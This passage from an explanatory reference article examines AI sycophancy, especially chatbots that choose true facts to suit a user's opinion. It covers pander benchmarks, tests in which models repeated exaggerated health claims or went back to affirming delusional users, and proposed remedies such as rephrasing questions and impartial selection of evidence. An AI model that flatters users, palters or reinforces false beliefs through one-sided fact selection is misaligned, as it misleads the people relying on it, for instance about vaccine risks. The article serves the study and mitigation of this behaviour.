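| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |

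All 18 models in the study pandered more when they were following instructions. In one example, a user asked for text for a sign with an exaggerated health claim. Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with the number corrected. The worried user might similarly move from asking about the flu shot to asking for a leaflet warning her neighbours about it. Botas and colleagues kept only the requests where accuracy clearly mattered, because someone preparing for a debate, for example, may reasonably want arguments for one side.

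This measure comes closer to measuring π than SycEval does, because it compares replies on the same claim to users with different opinions. It can also detect a reply that leans towards the user without endorsing her view. But it covers only single messages, and a rise in support could come from false statements or a reassuring tone as easily as from selected facts. It may also miss what happens during a search. GPT-5.6 Sol pandered only mildly on this measure, yet it was among the models most affected by a wrong suggestion in Xiao and Yu's experiment.

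Selecting which true facts to present also fits awkwardly into other classifications of sycophancy. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* reports that researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy distinguish numerical sycophancy, where the chatbot moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. A factual sycophant could avoid both and still mislead the user through its choice of facts.

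A more direct test would count facts. A researcher could ask the same chatbot about flu shots twice, once as someone who doubts their safety and once as someone who defends it, and compare how often the true facts in its replies are alarming. In the model with two headlines and π = 0.5, the factual sycophant reports an alarming fact to 52% of doubters and 28% of defenders. The gap is always 0.48 × π with two headlines and almost exactly π with ten, so the test would give an estimate of π if the researcher knew how many facts the chatbot had found. With an impartial chatbot there would be no gap. (These are this reference's own calculations.)

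### Whether accuracy and agreement improve together

More knowledgeable chatbots are not reliably less sycophantic. Some newer models seem better in both respects. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate chatbot in Suzgun and colleagues' news test, at 95.6%, and its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, has one of the higher Pander Scores. This comparison is loose because the studies tested different versions on different tasks.

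There is also more direct evidence that sycophancy isn't mainly caused by ignorance. Some of the models that Huang tested write out their reasoning before replying, and when they gave in to the mistaken user, their reasoning often still contained the correct position. Teaching them more facts would not have changed those replies.

### Rules against misleading by omission

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules against misleading people with true statements. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is a form of lying. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model from intentionally creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may still choose what to emphasise out of compassion, as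 long as the result isn't misleading.

These rules would clearly prohibit the paltering that Costello and colleagues' instructions produced. It is less clear whether they cover sycophancy, because both refer to intention. The factual sycophant doesn't aim to mislead anyone, so a rule about effects would fit it better, such as one based on whether the user would change her mind if she knew what the chatbot had left out.

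A written rule also affects a chatbot only through training and testing, which outsiders can see little of. Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers, told LaMontagne that developers disclose little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help.

### Training and instructions

In the model, reducing sycophancy can lower the risk of delusional spiraling more than eliminating false statements does. When the level of sycophancy, π, is 0.5, restricting a sycophantic chatbot that can invent facts to true statements lowers the naive user's risk from about 31% to 6%. Cutting π to 0.1 while still letting the chatbot invent facts lowers the risk to 3%, and doing both lowers it to about 1%.

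Developers have tried to train sycophancy out of models for several years. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early attempt with Google's PaLM models, which would agree with a user's wrong sums even when they could identify the sums as wrong. Further training on simple artificial examples made the models less likely to repeat the user's opinion on questions with no correct answer, and stopped them from following it when it was wrong. The method worked best when the researchers left out examples with claims that the model couldn't already judge correctly.

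Instructing a chatbot takes less work than retraining it. The obvious instruction is not to be sycophantic, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that a short instruction not to agree with false premises, flatter the user or validate unfounded beliefs worked better than elaborate reasoning procedures in seven of eight model variants. Average remaining sycophancy was 1.16 with the short instruction and 1.42 with the elaborate procedures.

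In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that explicitly telling a model not to be sycophantic had only a moderate effect and sometimes backfired. Telling it to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite reduced sycophancy to nearly zero in all six models they tested, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. For the flu shot, the chatbot would compare the facts it was about to give with those it would have given someone who thought the vaccine was safe. A difference would show that it was selecting facts to suit the user's view.

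The two findings are compatible because the studies compared the plain instruction with different alternatives. A simple rule may work better than a complicated one but worse than changing how the model approaches the question.

### Rephrasing the user's question

Another approach is to hide the user's opinion from the chatbot. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compared chatbots' replies to questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine with their replies to the same questions rewritten as statements of opinion. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher for it. Statements with "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than those with "I believe".

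The team then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering. This reduced sycophancy substantially more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model did the rephrasing, so that the answering model saw only the question.

In Chandra and colleagues' model, perfect rephrasing would break the feedback loop, because a chatbot can't choose facts to suit an opinion it can't detect. In real conversations, a chatbot with access to earlier messages can still infer the user's opinion from them, so the software would have to rephrase or remove those too.

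A question can also be one-sided. Someone who asks "What's the evidence that the flu shot is dangerous?" is requesting only one kind of fact. A neutral version would be "What is known about the safety of the flu shot?" The institute's experiments used single messages on topics without a clearly correct answer, so they don't show how well rephrasing would work in a long conversation about vaccines.

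*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) takes a related approach to technical faults. If a user says that a machine has stopped because of a bad cable, the system treats the cable as one possible cause to investigate rather than as an observation. A chatbot could do the same with a user's theory about physics or vaccines and search for evidence on each alternative.

### Corrections that fade

The effect of an instruction at the start of a conversation may not last. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, November 2026) describes small tests in which AI models played delusional users. Telling the chatbot on the fourth turn to be honest made it challenge the user, as did asking it to assess its own behaviour or telling it that its replies had made the user more confident. But each time, models such as DeepSeek and Qwen went back to affirming the delusion within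 a few turns of the user returning to it.

When Luthra showed the same claims to the chatbot outside the conversation, it criticised them correctly. Luthra suspects that the chatbot's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, but has not tested this. The idea fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier messages had a larger average effect on its later ones than the user's messages did.

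Most of Luthra's interventions used a single model, and fading isn't inevitable. In another study with simulated delusional users, reported by 404 Media, the safest models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious as the conversations went on. For models that do drift, a method that acts on every message, such as rephrasing, seems more promising than an occasional reminder. A developer could also have a second model judge the user's claim without seeing the conversation, since Luthra's models gave sound criticism in that setting.

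### Showing both sides

Telling a chatbot to look for opposing evidence seems the most direct remedy for selection. Xiao and Yu tested instructions to seek counter-evidence or read both sides after the user had suggested a wrong answer. Some instructions made a model open contrary documents more often, but its accuracy fell. In other cases, accuracy improved although the model opened hardly any more contrary documents. The experiments were exploratory, but they suggest that developers can't judge such a remedy just by counting the opposing sources a chatbot reads.

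Even a chatbot that reads and reports both sides can give a poor picture of the evidence, as Weatherall and colleagues' fair-minded journalist did. Avoiding this requires a clearer idea of what counts as a fair selection of evidence.

### What an impartial selection would be

An answer can include only a few of the relevant facts, so correcting sycophantic selection means choosing those facts better. Picking a true fact at random, as the impartial chatbot does, works in the model because the user knows how often alarming headlines appear when vaccines are safe. Real readers don't know this, and newspapers report severe reactions but not the thousands of people who only had a sore arm. A chatbot that picked vaccine stories at random would therefore make vaccination look far more dangerous than it is.

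Choosing facts at random also leaves out most of the evidence. Suppose 30 independent facts of the model's usual strength bear on the question, 18 reassuring and 12 alarming. An undecided reader who saw all 30 would end up at about 11 to 1 in favour of safety. If the chatbot has room for only five and keeps the proportions, it reports three reassuring and two alarming, and the same reader reaches only 3 to 2. (These odds are this reference's own calculations.) The chatbot would do better to say that 18 of the 30 facts favour safety and then give examples. With real evidence, it would summarise large studies before mentioning single cases.

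Another standard is that two users who ask the same question should get the same facts whatever they believe. Developers can test this without knowing the right answer. It would remove the feedback loop, but a propagandist who gave everyone the same alarming facts would still meet it. It can also be too strict. A user who fears autism should hear about the autism studies, while one who fears an allergic reaction should hear how rare those are and whether her own allergies matter. A user's concerns and circumstances should affect which topics the chatbot covers, but her opinion should not determine whether the facts it chooses support her view.

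The most demanding standard is that the chatbot's selection of facts should leave the user with roughly the belief she would have after reading and understanding all the evidence. A selection of true facts that misleads her fails this standard, but the chatbot can still leave out anything that wouldn't change her mind. Someone has to judge what all the evidence supports, though. For flu vaccines, a developer can use large trials and safety reviews. For many political and scientific disputes, experts disagree about how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, and a developer who settled that question would be choosing what millions of users read.

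Chatbots don't need to meet this standard perfectly to be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann write that their evidence should ease worries about sycophantic AI confirming what people already believe, since their standard chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average. Choosing some facts because they agree with the user may even help. Raux compares this to advice from a friend, which people may accept more readily when it is given kindly. If a chatbot first tells the worried user that she is right about 1976, she might be more willing to read its explanation of how small the risk is now.
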